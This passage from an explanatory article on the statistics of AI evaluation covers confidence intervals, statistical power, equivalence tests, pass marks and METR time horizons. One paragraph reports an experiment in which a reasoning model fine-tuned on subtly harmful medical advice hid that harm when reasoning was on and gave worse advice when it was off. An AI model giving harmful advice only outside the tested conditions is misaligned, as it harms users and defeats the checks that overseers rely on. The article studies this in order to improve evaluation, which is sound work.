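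The formula fails most clearly near 0% and 100%. If a model gets none of 20 questions right, the formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 0% to 0%, even though 20 failures don't prove that the model could never succeed. If it gets one right, the interval runs from −4.6% to 14.6%, which includes impossible negative scores. Both faults appeared when Bowyer and colleagues applied the formula to real results from a 20-question test of tool use.

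They recommend two alternatives. The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, contains every true accuracy $\theta$ that the observed score would not reject in a two-sided normal test. It calculates the standard error from each candidate $\theta$ instead of from the score. With $z = 1.96$, the limits are

$$\frac{\bar{s} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm \frac{z}{2n}\sqrt{4n\bar{s}(1-\bar{s}) + z^2}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

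For the late checkpoint, the numerator is $0.38 + 0.0192 \pm 0.0098\sqrt{94.24 + 3.84}$, or $0.399 \pm 0.097$. Dividing by 1.038 gives limits of 29.1% and 47.8%.

The other alternative is Bayesian. It starts with a prior, a distribution that describes what true accuracies were plausible before the test, and updates it with the results. If every accuracy from 0 to 1 was equally plausible beforehand, then after $S$ right answers out of $n$ the distribution is

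$$\theta \sim \text{Beta}(1 + S,\; 1 + n - S)$$

Under the Beta-Bernoulli model, 38 right out of 100 gives the posterior distribution Beta(39, 63), and its middle 95% also runs from 29.1% to 47.8%.

| Result | Usual interval | Wilson | Beta-Bernoulli |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 of 100 | 28.5% to 47.5% | 29.1% to 47.8% | 29.1% to 47.8% |
| 0 of 20 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 16.1% | 0.1% to 16.1% |

The method barely changes the late checkpoint's result, but it makes a large difference in the second row. A model that failed all 20 questions could still have a true success rate of around 15%.

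Given the prior, there is a 95% probability that the true accuracy lies in the Bayesian interval. Many people wrongly read a confidence interval this way. The posterior distribution also gives the probability that the true accuracy is above 25%, which is 62% for the early checkpoint, 92% for the middle one and 99.8% for the late one. These figures depend on the prior. Someone who expected most early checkpoints to perform at chance would use a prior concentrated around 25%, and would be less convinced that the middle checkpoint is better than guessing.

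The main simulations slightly favour the Bayesian method because they drew the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the method uses as its prior. Bowyer and colleagues also tried other distributions, and the Bayesian interval's coverage was generally no worse than the usual interval's. The Wilson interval assumes that questions are independent, so it is unsuitable when they are clustered. Miller's clustered formula also gave intervals that were too narrow on small tests, and only a Bayesian model that included the clusters achieved the right coverage.

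### These questions or questions like them

All these intervals treat the questions as a sample. The uncertainty is smaller if you only want to know how the model does on this particular benchmark. If the late checkpoint always gives the same answers, its benchmark accuracy is exactly 38%, but its generalized accuracy, meaning its accuracy on similar questions, still has a standard error of 4.9 points.

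NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the agency's February 2026 publication AI 800-3, explains that the usual standard error is valid for generalized accuracy but too large for benchmark accuracy, because it includes variation from the choice of test questions. Two models can therefore differ significantly on a benchmark even when the evidence is too weak to show that they differ on similar questions.

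AI 800-3 recommends considering a generalized linear mixed model, a type of regression that is common in other fields. A simple version for right-or-wrong answers is

$$\log\frac{P(\text{right})}{1 - P(\text{right})} = a_m - d_i$$

where $a_m$ is the ability of AI model $m$ and $d_i$ is the difficulty of question $i$. The regression is "mixed" because it estimates a separate fixed value for each AI model but treats the difficulties as random draws from a distribution. NIST applied this approach to 22 language models on three benchmarks. It gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy to the ordinary average, with narrower confidence intervals.

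Question-level results also provide information that an average cannot. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, models had the most difficulty with chemistry, and the question writers' difficulty labels had little relation to how the models did. A group of models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench tasks, one about reading tables and one about logical fallacies. Compared with the fallacy task, their results on the table task varied less between attempts at the same question but more between questions. By Miller's formula, repeated answers would therefore improve precision more for the fallacy score, and additional questions would improve it more for the table score.

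The narrower intervals require more assumptions, for example about how difficulty is distributed. NIST notes that testers can check some of these against the data. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) shows that Miller's formulas for comparing two models are special cases of a mixed model. It also warns that the results can be trusted only if the random part of the regression is set up correctly, and gives its own first attempt as an example of getting this wrong.

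### What a significant result leaves open

Even with the right null and a sound standard error, a significant result may reflect a tiny effect. If the early checkpoint had scored 26% on 10,000 questions instead of 100, its p-value would have been 0.011, and Ruth would have concluded that the ability was present at that checkpoint. A model that knew the answers to 1.3% of the questions and guessed the rest would get that score on average. Under her rule, using a longer test can move the ability's onset to an earlier checkpoint without any change in the model.

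Beating chance also doesn't show which skill produced the score. *Validity*, a textbook chapter from Stanford's AIMS Lab, distinguishes between generalizing from a sample of questions to similar questions and generalizing to the ability the test is supposed to measure. Standard errors cover only the first. Chandak and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B hard mathematics problems with and without multiple-choice options and compared the marks. Agreement was 0.26, where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. In 85% of the disagreements, the model picked the right option but could not produce the answer without the options.

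A model that scores significantly better than guessing can still fail often, which is Omar's objection to the late checkpoint. Even a model with a high average can behave erratically. *NIST benchmark reliability*, a comment from Princeton researchers on NIST's draft guidance, calls accuracy "necessary but insufficient" and argues that testing should treat reliability as a separate objective. It draws on more than 500 benchmark runs of 14 models, scored on twelve measures of reliability. The researchers call their findings preliminary but consistent with field reports that AI agents do less well in use than their benchmark scores suggest.

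## How many questions are needed, and when a capability can be called absent

The middle checkpoint scored 31% on Ruth's test, which was not significantly better than guessing. A guesser could easily get that score, but so could a model whose true accuracy is 31%. To interpret the result, Ruth needs to know how often such a model would fail to score significantly better than guessing on her test.

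### Power and the minimum detectable effect

The power of a test is the probability that it gives a significant result when an effect of a stated size is real. Ruth's lowest significant score is 33 out of 100. A model with a true accuracy of 31% reaches it with probability

$$P(X \geq 33) = \sum_{j=33}^{100} \binom{100}{j}\, 0.31^j\, 0.69^{100-j} \approx 0.37$$

Her test would therefore miss this model's skill nearly two times in three. When it did detect the skill, the score would be too high, because every passing score is at least two points above the model's true accuracy.

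More questions increase the power by shrinking the standard error. For a one-sided test, the number needed to tell a true accuracy $p_1$ from a chance level $p_0$ is approximately

$$n = \left(\frac{z_\alpha\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + z_\beta\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1 - p_0}\right)^2$$

Here $z_\alpha$ is 1.645 for a significance level of 0.05, and $z_\beta$ is 0.84 for a power of 80%, a common target. With $p_0 = 0.25$ and $p_1 = 0.31$, the formula gives 337, so Ruth needs roughly 340 questions, or slightly more for the exact test. Because the formula squares the difference $p_1 - p_0$, halving it roughly quadruples the number of questions. Detecting a true accuracy of 26% would take about 11,700 questions.

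The minimum detectable effect is the smallest effect that a test of a given length will detect with the chosen power:

| Questions | Lowest significant score | Power if true accuracy is 31% | Minimum detectable effect (80% power) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33% | 37% | 11.5 points above chance |
| 340 | 29.1% | 79% | 6.1 points |
| 1,000 | 27.4% | over 99% | 3.6 points |
| 10,000 | 25.7% | practically 100% | 1.1 points |

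Suppose the three checkpoints had scored the same 26%, 31% and 38% on a test of 1,000 questions. The early checkpoint's p-value would be 0.24, still far from significant, but the middle one's would be about 0.00001. Ruth would now conclude that the ability appeared at the second checkpoint instead of the third. Schaeffer and colleagues found the same effect when they tested small models on more arithmetic questions.

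These figures assume independent questions. On a test as clustered as DROP, where the correct standard error is three times the ordinary one, Ruth would need about nine times as many questions. According to *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026), sample-size planning is routine in the empirical sciences but rare in language model evaluation, where a benchmark's size usually depends on the dataset it came from.

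### Comparing two models

Testers often want to know whether one model is better than another. Miller recommends giving both models the same questions and analysing the difference between their scores on each one. Some questions are hard for both models and some are easy for both, and this shared variation cancels out in the differences. To detect a true difference of $\delta$ between models A and B, the number of independent questions needed is

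$$n = V\left(\frac{z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta}{\delta}\right)^2, \qquad V = \frac{\sigma_A^2}{K_A} + \frac{\sigma_B^2}{K_B} + \omega^2$$

Here $V$ is the variance of the difference between the two models' scores on a question, and $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 0.05 level. The term $\omega^2$ is the variance across questions of the gap between the models' average scores, if each model answered every question many times. The terms $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of each model's score between answers to the same question, and $K_A$ and $K_B$ are the numbers of answers each model gives per question.

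Miller's example assumes that $\omega^2$ is 1/9 and that scores don't vary by chance when a question is repeated, as when testers score the probability the model assigns to the right option. Under these assumptions, detecting a difference of 3 percentage points with 80% power takes about 969 questions. Miller concludes that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000.

The example contains an arithmetic error. Miller assumes that both models' scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a correlation of 0.5. That gives $\omega^2 = 1/12 + 1/12 - 2/24 = 1/12$, which lowers the required number of questions to about 727. The assumption that answers involve no luck has a larger effect. If each model gives one answer per question, marked right or wrong, and both $\sigma^2$ terms are 1/6, the required number rises to about 3,600.

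Testers who cannot add questions can instead solve the formula for the minimum detectable effect. Miller calculates that, with 198 questions, taking ten answers per question rather than one reduces the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 points to 7.5.

The McNemar test makes the paired comparison for right-or-wrong marks. It uses only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, and tests whether they favour one model more than coin tosses would. The late checkpoint got seven more questions right than the middle one. If it gained seven and lost none, the two-sided p-value is $2 \times (1/2)^7$, or 0.016. If it gained 20 and lost 13, the p-value is about 0.30. Testers therefore need to keep the result for each question, because the two mean scores alone are not enough to determine whether the checkpoints differ significantly.

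*Evidence Sufficiency and Model Comparisons in MexRegQA* (2026), which examines a test about Mexican regulations, checks whether a difference between two systems on 98 questions is significant. The reference system had a perfect score, so a rival had to make at least six errors for the difference to be significant. The smallest significant difference in observed scores was therefore about six percentage points. The minimum detectable effect is larger, because a rival with a true error rate of 6% would make six or more errors only a little over half the time.

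### Tests that would have missed the effect

A non-significant result is evidence against an effect only if the test had a good chance of detecting it. Ruth's 100-question test has 87% power to detect a true accuracy of 38%. The early checkpoint's failure is therefore fair evidence that its true accuracy is below 38%, but weak evidence that it has no skill, since a model with a true accuracy of 31% would fail more often than it passed.

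Some researchers check a method's power by planting an effect of known size and counting how often the method finds it. *CleanScore* (2026) describes an audit that tests whether a model has an unfair advantage on the published wording of a benchmark's questions. In simulations with 200 GSM8K problems and 200 control problems, the audit detected a 5-point advantage 1% of the time, a 10-point advantage 13% of the time and a 20-point advantage 91% of the time. Finding no advantage in an audit of that size would be some evidence against a very large advantage, but almost none against a small one.

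Other methods have even less statistical power. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) tests a procedure for finding types of question on which a model fails unusually often. In two set-ups, the true difference in failure rates had to be 36 to 37 percentage points for the procedure to confirm a planted pattern about 80% of the time. In a third, it had to be 46 to 47 points.

A small estimate can mislead in the same way as a non-significant one. *JudgeSense* (2026) measures how much prompt wording affects AI models that grade other models' answers. On three of its four tasks, 36 of the 68 usable comparisons had a minimum detectable effect larger than the effect they reported. The paper warns that a small estimate from such a comparison is not evidence of a small effect, and it bases its main conclusions on pooled results instead.

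### When every attempt fails

Testers often look for a capability that guessing would almost never imitate, such as writing a working program, and find no successes at all. If the true success rate is $p$ and the attempts are independent, the probability of $N$ failures in a row is $(1-p)^N$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^N = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

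At any higher success rate, a run of $N$ failures would happen less than 5% of the time. The approximation works because $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small, and $-\ln 0.05$ is 2.996.

| Attempts, all failed | Exact upper bound | 3/N |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.3% |

The bound for 20 attempts is a little lower than the 16% from the Wilson interval for the same result, mainly because the Wilson interval is two-sided and leaves only 2.5% in each tail.

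A hundred failures without a success still allow a success rate of nearly 3%. A model with that rate would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in another hundred attempts, which matters if a user can retry easily and recognise a success. To bring the upper bound on the success rate below one in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 attempts without a success. A single success among $N$ attempts raises the bound to about $4.7/N$.

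In practice, researchers often declare failure after far fewer attempts. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict which questions they could solve. They labelled an open-ended mathematics problem as one to hand to a stronger system if the model failed all five attempts. Yang and colleagues say that their labels define capability under this sampling procedure. The labels are a reasonable basis for deciding when to ask for help, but a poor basis for saying that the model cannot solve a problem, because a model that solves a problem 20% of the time would fail all five attempts about a third of the time.

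The bound also depends on what the testers repeated. Suppose they make ten attempts at each of ten problems, and the model always fails in the same way on a given problem. The 100 failures then count as only ten independent ones, so the upper bound on the share of such problems the model can solve is 26%, not 3%. The bound applies only to the prompts, tools and settings the testers used. Refusals can't establish a bound, however many there are, because they don't show what the model would do if it tried.

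### Equivalence tests

On a multiple-choice test, testers can calculate the highest true accuracy compatible with the score. They cannot wait for a run of failures, because even a model with no relevant knowledge gets some answers right. The early checkpoint scored 26%, and the one-sided 95% upper limit on its true accuracy is about 34%. If the model either knows an answer or guesses among four options, it could still know about 12% of the answers.

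To argue that an ability is absent, Ruth has to decide in advance how much ability would be too little to matter. If she chooses a margin of 5 points above the 25% expected from guessing, her null hypothesis is that the checkpoint's true accuracy is at least 30%, instead of the usual one that it is guessing. She rejects this hypothesis only if a model with at least 30% accuracy would rarely score that low by chance.

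To pass this test on 100 questions, a checkpoint would have to score 22 or lower, which is below chance. The early checkpoint's 26 has a p-value of about 0.22, so Ruth has not shown that it has an ability or that it lacks one. The test is too short, since even a guesser would pass only 29% of the time. With about 500 questions, a guesser would pass 80% of the time. With 1,000, a score of 26% would have a p-value of about 0.003, and Ruth could say that any skill the checkpoint has adds less than 5 points to its score.

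Omar can show absence more easily, because he counts any accuracy below 50% as absence. A model with a true accuracy of 50% would score 38 or lower on 100 questions only about 1% of the time. The late checkpoint's score therefore supports both Omar's verdict that the ability is absent and Ruth's verdict that it is present, each by their own definition.

To show that two models are equally good to within the margin $m$, testers need two one-sided tests (TOST), because either model could be better. One test has to reject the possibility that model A is better by $m$ or more, and the other has to reject the possibility that model B is better by that much. At the 0.05 level, this amounts to checking that the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between $-m$ and $+m$.

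Companies often claim that a compressed model, which stores its parameters less precisely to save memory, performs practically the same as the original. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, audited published claims of this kind. None of the 16 eligible sources had stated a numerical margin in advance, and none had released the question-by-question results that a reader would need to run a paired test on the same tasks.

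Singh also calculated how many questions such claims require. If $p_d$ is the share of questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong, the formula is

$$n = \left(\frac{(1.645 + 0.84)\sqrt{p_d}}{m}\right)^2$$

Singh compressed the same model in two ways and tested both versions on 1,000 GSM8K problems. Their average scores differed by only 0.58 points, but on 17.7% of the problems one version was right and the other wrong. Showing that the two versions are equivalent to within 2 points would take 2,730 problems, according to the formula.

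The true requirement is higher, at about 3,780. The formula assumes that the two versions are equally good, so chance differences in either direction can make the test fail. Singh's figure of 0.84 allows for chance in only one direction, which makes the power about 60% instead of the stated 80%. Replacing 0.84 with 1.28 gives the intended power.

The difficulty of a benchmark does not determine how many questions are needed. At typical rates of disagreement between a compressed model and its original, Singh's formula gives 2,164 questions for MMLU and 749 for GPQA, which is harder. The MMLU figure is higher because compression switched more answers between right and wrong on that benchmark.

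Of the 11 claims reported in enough detail to assess, 10 were based on evaluations with more questions than Singh's formula required for a 2-point margin. The eleventh had too few questions under one estimate of the disagreement rate but enough under another. However, the sources had not run equivalence tests on these evaluations.

Singh collected 1,398 comparisons between models from around 2023 and versions of them that volunteers had compressed, mostly on small sets of questions. Only 4.9% of the comparisons established that the two versions scored within 2 points of each other, while 26.5% showed a significant difference and 69.2% showed neither. A few showed both, because a difference can be statistically significant but smaller than 2 points.

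In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) applies similar principles to changes in a model's behaviour after further training. Kaplan sets equivalence bounds in advance and, when the method detects no change, uses them to report how large a change could have gone unnoticed. Kaplan also compares two samples of answers from the same model, a comparison that should show no difference.

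One of Kaplan's experiments shows why such a bound applies only to the conditions tested. Kaplan fine-tuned a reasoning model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, it behaved indistinguishably from a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of its training advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, the same model behaved worse as the harmful share increased. A tester who used only the default setting could have reported a tight bound on the change in behaviour and missed the change that appeared with reasoning off.

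### GPT-3 and the Word in Context test

The Word in Context benchmark tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences, so guessing scores 50%. GPT-3 failed with one solved example in the prompt, and Chinchilla failed too. GPT-3's failure led its developers to suspect the model's design. According to Wei and colleagues, the developers proposed training a model of similar size that could read text in both directions, whereas GPT-3 reads only from left to right. The larger PaLM later succeeded on the same test.

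The null result revealed little about the cause, since a single score cannot show whether a model failed because of its design, size, training data or prompt. There was also a hint of success: GPT-3 scored about 55% on the development questions when the prompt included several solved examples. It did not keep this advantage on the separate test set, and Wei and colleagues do not attribute the advantage to scale. An advantage this small is hard to confirm or rule out, because distinguishing a true accuracy of 55% from chance on a two-option test takes about 620 questions at 80% power.

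The PaLM models provided the missing comparison because they also process text from left to right and were trained in several sizes. The 62-billion-parameter model took about as much computation to train as GPT-3. Performance jumped between that model and the 540-billion-parameter one, which took about ten times as much computation.

This shows that a left-to-right model can do the task. It does not show that design is irrelevant, because a model that reads in both directions might have succeeded at a smaller size. Wei and colleagues also noted that even the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models did no better than guessing on dozens of BIG-Bench tasks, and they described those tasks as prime candidates for future emergence.

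### A trial of AI help for beginners in biology

The same problem arises when researchers test whether a model makes people more capable. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. Of these, 76 had ordinary internet access, and 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers turned off. Everyone worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

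The researchers registered in advance that their main outcome would be the share of people who completed a core set of three tasks. The staff who assessed the work did not know which group it came from. The main analysis counted everyone who entered the trial, including the 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the core set. The one-sided p-value was 0.76, so there was no sign that AI had helped. The results for single tasks, which were secondary outcomes apart from the preliminary one, were more mixed:

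| Outcome | Difference in success rate (AI minus internet) | Ratio of success rates | 95% interval for the ratio | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | −1.4 points | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 | 0.76 |
| Core task A | +13.6 | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 | 0.06 |
| Core task B | −2.8 | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 | 0.75 |
| Core task C | +6.3 | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 | 0.19 |
| Preliminary task | +4.2 | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 | 0.33 |
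| Final task | +3.8 | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 | 0.29 |

The trial had less power than its designers intended. They had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core set, and about 75 people per group would have given 90% power to detect that difference. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. With five completions in the internet group, the AI group would have needed 13, or 17%, for a significant result.

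Hong and colleagues later calculated power using the completion rate observed in the internet group, 6.6%. Power was about 36% to detect a doubling of the odds of completing the core set and 73% to detect a tripling. Doubling the odds would have raised the completion rate to about 12.3%. This calculation is legitimate because it uses the observed rate only for the comparison group and takes the effect size from outside the data.

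The trial excluded different effects depending on whether one measures the difference in completion rates or their ratio. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 9.9 points lower with AI to 6.9 points higher, which excludes the 21.6-point gain in the trial's plan and the 15-point gain that forecasters predicted. But both gains amounted to a little more than a doubling, and the interval for the ratio extends to 2.62, so it does not exclude them. The data therefore rule out a large rise in the share of beginners who succeed within eight weeks, but not a doubling of a small share. Someone estimating how many additional people could do the work may care more about the ratio.

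The secondary results suggest a modest benefit. On core task A, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 people who attended nearly all sessions, the success rates were 79.7% and 62.5% (p = 0.025). Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing several tasks, on the grounds that each measures a different skill. But if AI made no difference to any of five independent tasks, the chance of at least one p-value of 0.05 or less would still be 23%.

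After seeing that completion rates were low, the researchers fitted a Bayesian model to all five tasks together to use more of the data. The model estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. The upper limit for the core set in the main analysis is also 2.62, but it describes a different quantity.

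They also scored how many steps of each task a person had completed, instead of only success or failure. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps. For the four tasks analysed this way, the probability that AI helped people progress further ranged from 81% to 96%. Like partial credit in arithmetic, this score captures progress that an all-or-nothing outcome misses, but it cannot show that the progress would have led to more completions.

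Hong and colleagues conclude that the models "did not substantially increase novice completion of complex laboratory procedures". That is fair if "substantially" means by more than about 7 percentage points. They designed the trial to detect a benefit and did not set an equivalence margin, so it cannot establish that AI help made no difference. They also advise against using the result as a worst-case estimate, partly because participants may not have used the models as effectively as possible, and both models and users' skills are improving.

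A follow-up trial designed to detect a doubling of the odds would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as Hong and colleagues recruited. This estimate uses the usual formula for comparing two groups, with completion rates of 6.6% and 12.3% and 80% power.

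## Where the pass mark is set

A longer test gives a more precise score, but somebody still has to decide how high the score must be. Researchers use three kinds of pass mark, and a model can meet one and fail another.

Ruth's pass mark, any score significantly above chance, falls as the test gets longer. Omar's is a mean score of 50%, whatever the length of the test. Other researchers ask each question several times and count only the questions that the model gets right often enough, such as at least eight times in ten.

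The late checkpoint meets Ruth's pass mark but not Omar's. If the rule instead requires eight correct answers in ten attempts at a question, the result depends on how the checkpoint's correct answers are spread across the questions. With a 38% chance of getting each question right, it will reach eight out of ten by chance on only about one question in 100. If it reliably answers 17 questions correctly and answers the rest at random, it will reach eight out of ten on those 17 and almost never on the others.

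### One curve and three dates

Suppose accuracy on a four-option test rises smoothly with training computation $C$, measured in FLOP:

$$A(C) = 0.25 + \frac{0.75}{1 + e^{-2(\log_{10} C - 23)}}$$

Very small models score 25% and very large ones approach 100%. To find the onset for a pass mark $\tau$, we set $A(C) = \tau$ and solve for the computation:

$$\log_{10} C = 23 + \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{\tau - 0.25}{1 - \tau}$$

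For a mark of 50%, the fraction is 0.25/0.5, its logarithm is −0.69, and the onset is at $10^{22.65}$ FLOP. The last column of the table is for a hypothetical developer that reaches the 30% mark in January 2024 and quadruples its computation each year.

| Pass mark | Computation at onset (FLOP) | Date of onset |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.8 × 10²¹ | January 2024 |
| 50% | 4.5 × 10²² | August 2025 |
| 80% | 3.2 × 10²³ | January 2027 |

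Raising the pass mark from 30% to 80% delays the onset by three years and multiplies the computation at onset by 67, although every row uses the same models and scores.

The onset Ruth finds depends on how many questions her test has. On this curve, she has an 80% chance of detecting the ability at about 1.4 × 10²² FLOP with 100 questions, and at about one-eighteenth of that computation with 10,000.

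The steepness of the curve determines how much the choice of mark matters. If the 2 in the exponent were 20, the onsets for 30% and 80% would differ by a factor of only 1.5, or less than four months. A researcher who thinks an ability appeared suddenly can test this by calculating its onset for several pass marks. The rise was steep if the onsets are close together, but if they are years apart, the date depends mostly on the choice of mark.

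### Why the verdict jumps

A verdict of "present" or "absent" converts the accuracy curve into a step:

$$V(C) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } A(C) \geq \tau \\ 0 & \text{if } A(C) < \tau \end{cases}$$

For any continuous, steadily rising curve that crosses $\tau$, the verdict changes from 0 to 1 at a single point. A straight line that took ten orders of magnitude to climb from 25% to 100% would produce the same step as a nearly vertical curve, so a graph of verdicts can't show whether the ability developed suddenly. Marking single answers as right or wrong can create a similar jump, but giving partial credit doesn't prevent the jump in verdicts, because the pass mark is applied after the scores are averaged.

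Sampling error makes the step slightly less sharp. On 100 questions, a model with a true accuracy of 45% has an 18% chance of scoring at least 50%, while one with a true accuracy of 55% has an 87% chance. The second model is nearly five times as likely to be judged to have the capability, although its accuracy is only 10 points higher and, on the curve above, it needs only twice as much computation.

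### One success or success every time

When a model can attempt a task repeatedly, testers can require at least one success in $k$ attempts or success in all of them. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the probabilities are

$$P(\text{any of } k) = 1 - (1-p)^k, \qquad P(\text{all } k) = p^k$$

| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in 10 | Ten successes in 10 |
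|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | practically 0 |
| 20% | 89% | 0.00001% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 80% | practically 100% | 11% |
| 99% | practically 100% | 90% |

A model with a success rate of 20% has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts and almost no chance of succeeding in all ten. To have an even chance of passing, a model needs a success rate of 6.7% if the pass mark is one success in ten, and 93.3% if it is ten in ten.

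The any-of-$k$ rule suits tasks on which someone can easily recognise a success and discard the failures, such as writing a program that can be run against tests or a proof that a proof checker can verify. It also suits dangerous abilities for which one success is enough, such as breaking into a computer. The all-of-$k$ rule suits work that nobody checks, or in which each mistake does a lot of damage. For example, a model that gets one refund in ten right is not reliable enough to issue refunds unsupervised.

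Some researchers choose a rule in between. Yang and colleagues required one correct answer out of five for open-ended mathematics problems, but three out of five for multiple-choice science questions, because guessing succeeds more often on those. With ten options per question, five independent random guesses would include at least one correct answer 41% of the time, and three or more less than 1% of the time.

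The formulas apply to a single task, so for a whole test Wang and colleagues apply the any-of-$k$ formula to each problem's own success rate and average the results. The choice of rule can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose one model has a 30% chance on every problem, while another always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. With one attempt, the second model scores higher, 50% to 30%. With ten attempts and a rule of at least one success, the first scores higher, 97% to 50%. Wang and colleagues use this effect to explain why reinforcement learning can raise a model's score with one attempt and lower it with many. They say training pushes some problems' success rates towards 1 and others' towards 0.

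Real models show much of this unevenness. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, always succeeded on about a third of the software tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its success rate on each of the mixed tasks were 50%, its mean score would also be 50%. It would succeed in at least one of ten attempts on 67% of the tasks, and in all ten on 33%. Putting the mean score into the formulas would instead give 99.9% and 0.1%.

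Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, studied 26 AI models and found that when a model attempted the same task several times, all its attempts had the same result in 83% of cases. A statistical model that assumed a task's length determined the chance of success, and that attempts were independent, predicted about 60%.

### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses pass marks of 50% and 80% in its best-known measure but reports the results in human working time. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a human expert takes to do tasks that the model should complete half the time, not how long the model itself can work.

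METR's procedure has four steps:

1. It collects tasks with automatic scoring, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The version that METR used in early 2026 had 228.
2. It pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. Where it has no reliable times, as for 29% of the tasks, it uses an estimate, usually from an expert.
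3. It runs the model on each task several times, currently six, and marks every attempt as a success or a failure.
4. It fits an S-shaped curve to the results and finds the task length at which the curve crosses the pass mark.

METR (2026) gives the curve for a task of length $t$ as

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}}$$

The fit chooses two numbers for each model. The first, $h$, is the 50% horizon, and the second, $\beta$, is the steepness with which success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon for any other success rate $p$ follows from them:

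$$\text{horizon}_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

For 80%, the term in brackets is 1/4. If $\beta$ is small, the curve is shallow and the 80% horizon is far below the 50% one.

The 50% and 80% horizons are far apart. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes METR's results for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, a ratio of about 5.5. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, METR's figures are 11 hours 59 minutes and about 1 hour 10 minutes, a ratio of about 10. On the same fitted curve, the 99% horizon for Opus 4.6 would be under 20 seconds. METR does not publish 99% horizons because they would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could have a large effect on the result.

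The confidence intervals are also wide. METR calculates them by resampling task families, tasks and attempts, and they often extend by a factor of two in each direction. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the test has few very long tasks and many of those have estimated rather than measured times. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks were at least 16 hours long, and METR labelled readings above 16 hours unreliable.

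Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the new suite includes much longer tasks. Citing The Information, Faisal adds that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

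At that pace, horizons grow tenfold in about a year. If the ratio between Opus 4.6's two horizons is typical, the first model with an 80% horizon of 12 hours will arrive about a year after the first with a 50% horizon of 12 hours. Two people who agree on all of METR's data could therefore disagree by a year about when AI became able to do a day and a half of work.

### How the fitted curve moves the horizon

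METR's choice of curve affects both horizons. The S-shaped curve gives almost no probability to a model failing a very easy task, but models occasionally do, and those failures make the fitted curve shallower. METR tested the effect by changing the data for Opus 4.6 so that the model succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this only turned failures into successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to over 2 hours.

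Using other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. These changes mostly stay within the confidence intervals. METR considers task selection a larger source of uncertainty. When it left out the public tasks, about 15% of the suite, the 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 dropped to 7 hours 11 minutes.

*How to game the METR plot* gives a 2025 example of a poor fit. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on nearly 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, but its 50% horizon was only 59 minutes. It had failed every task lasting two to four hours, and those failures pulled the curve down.

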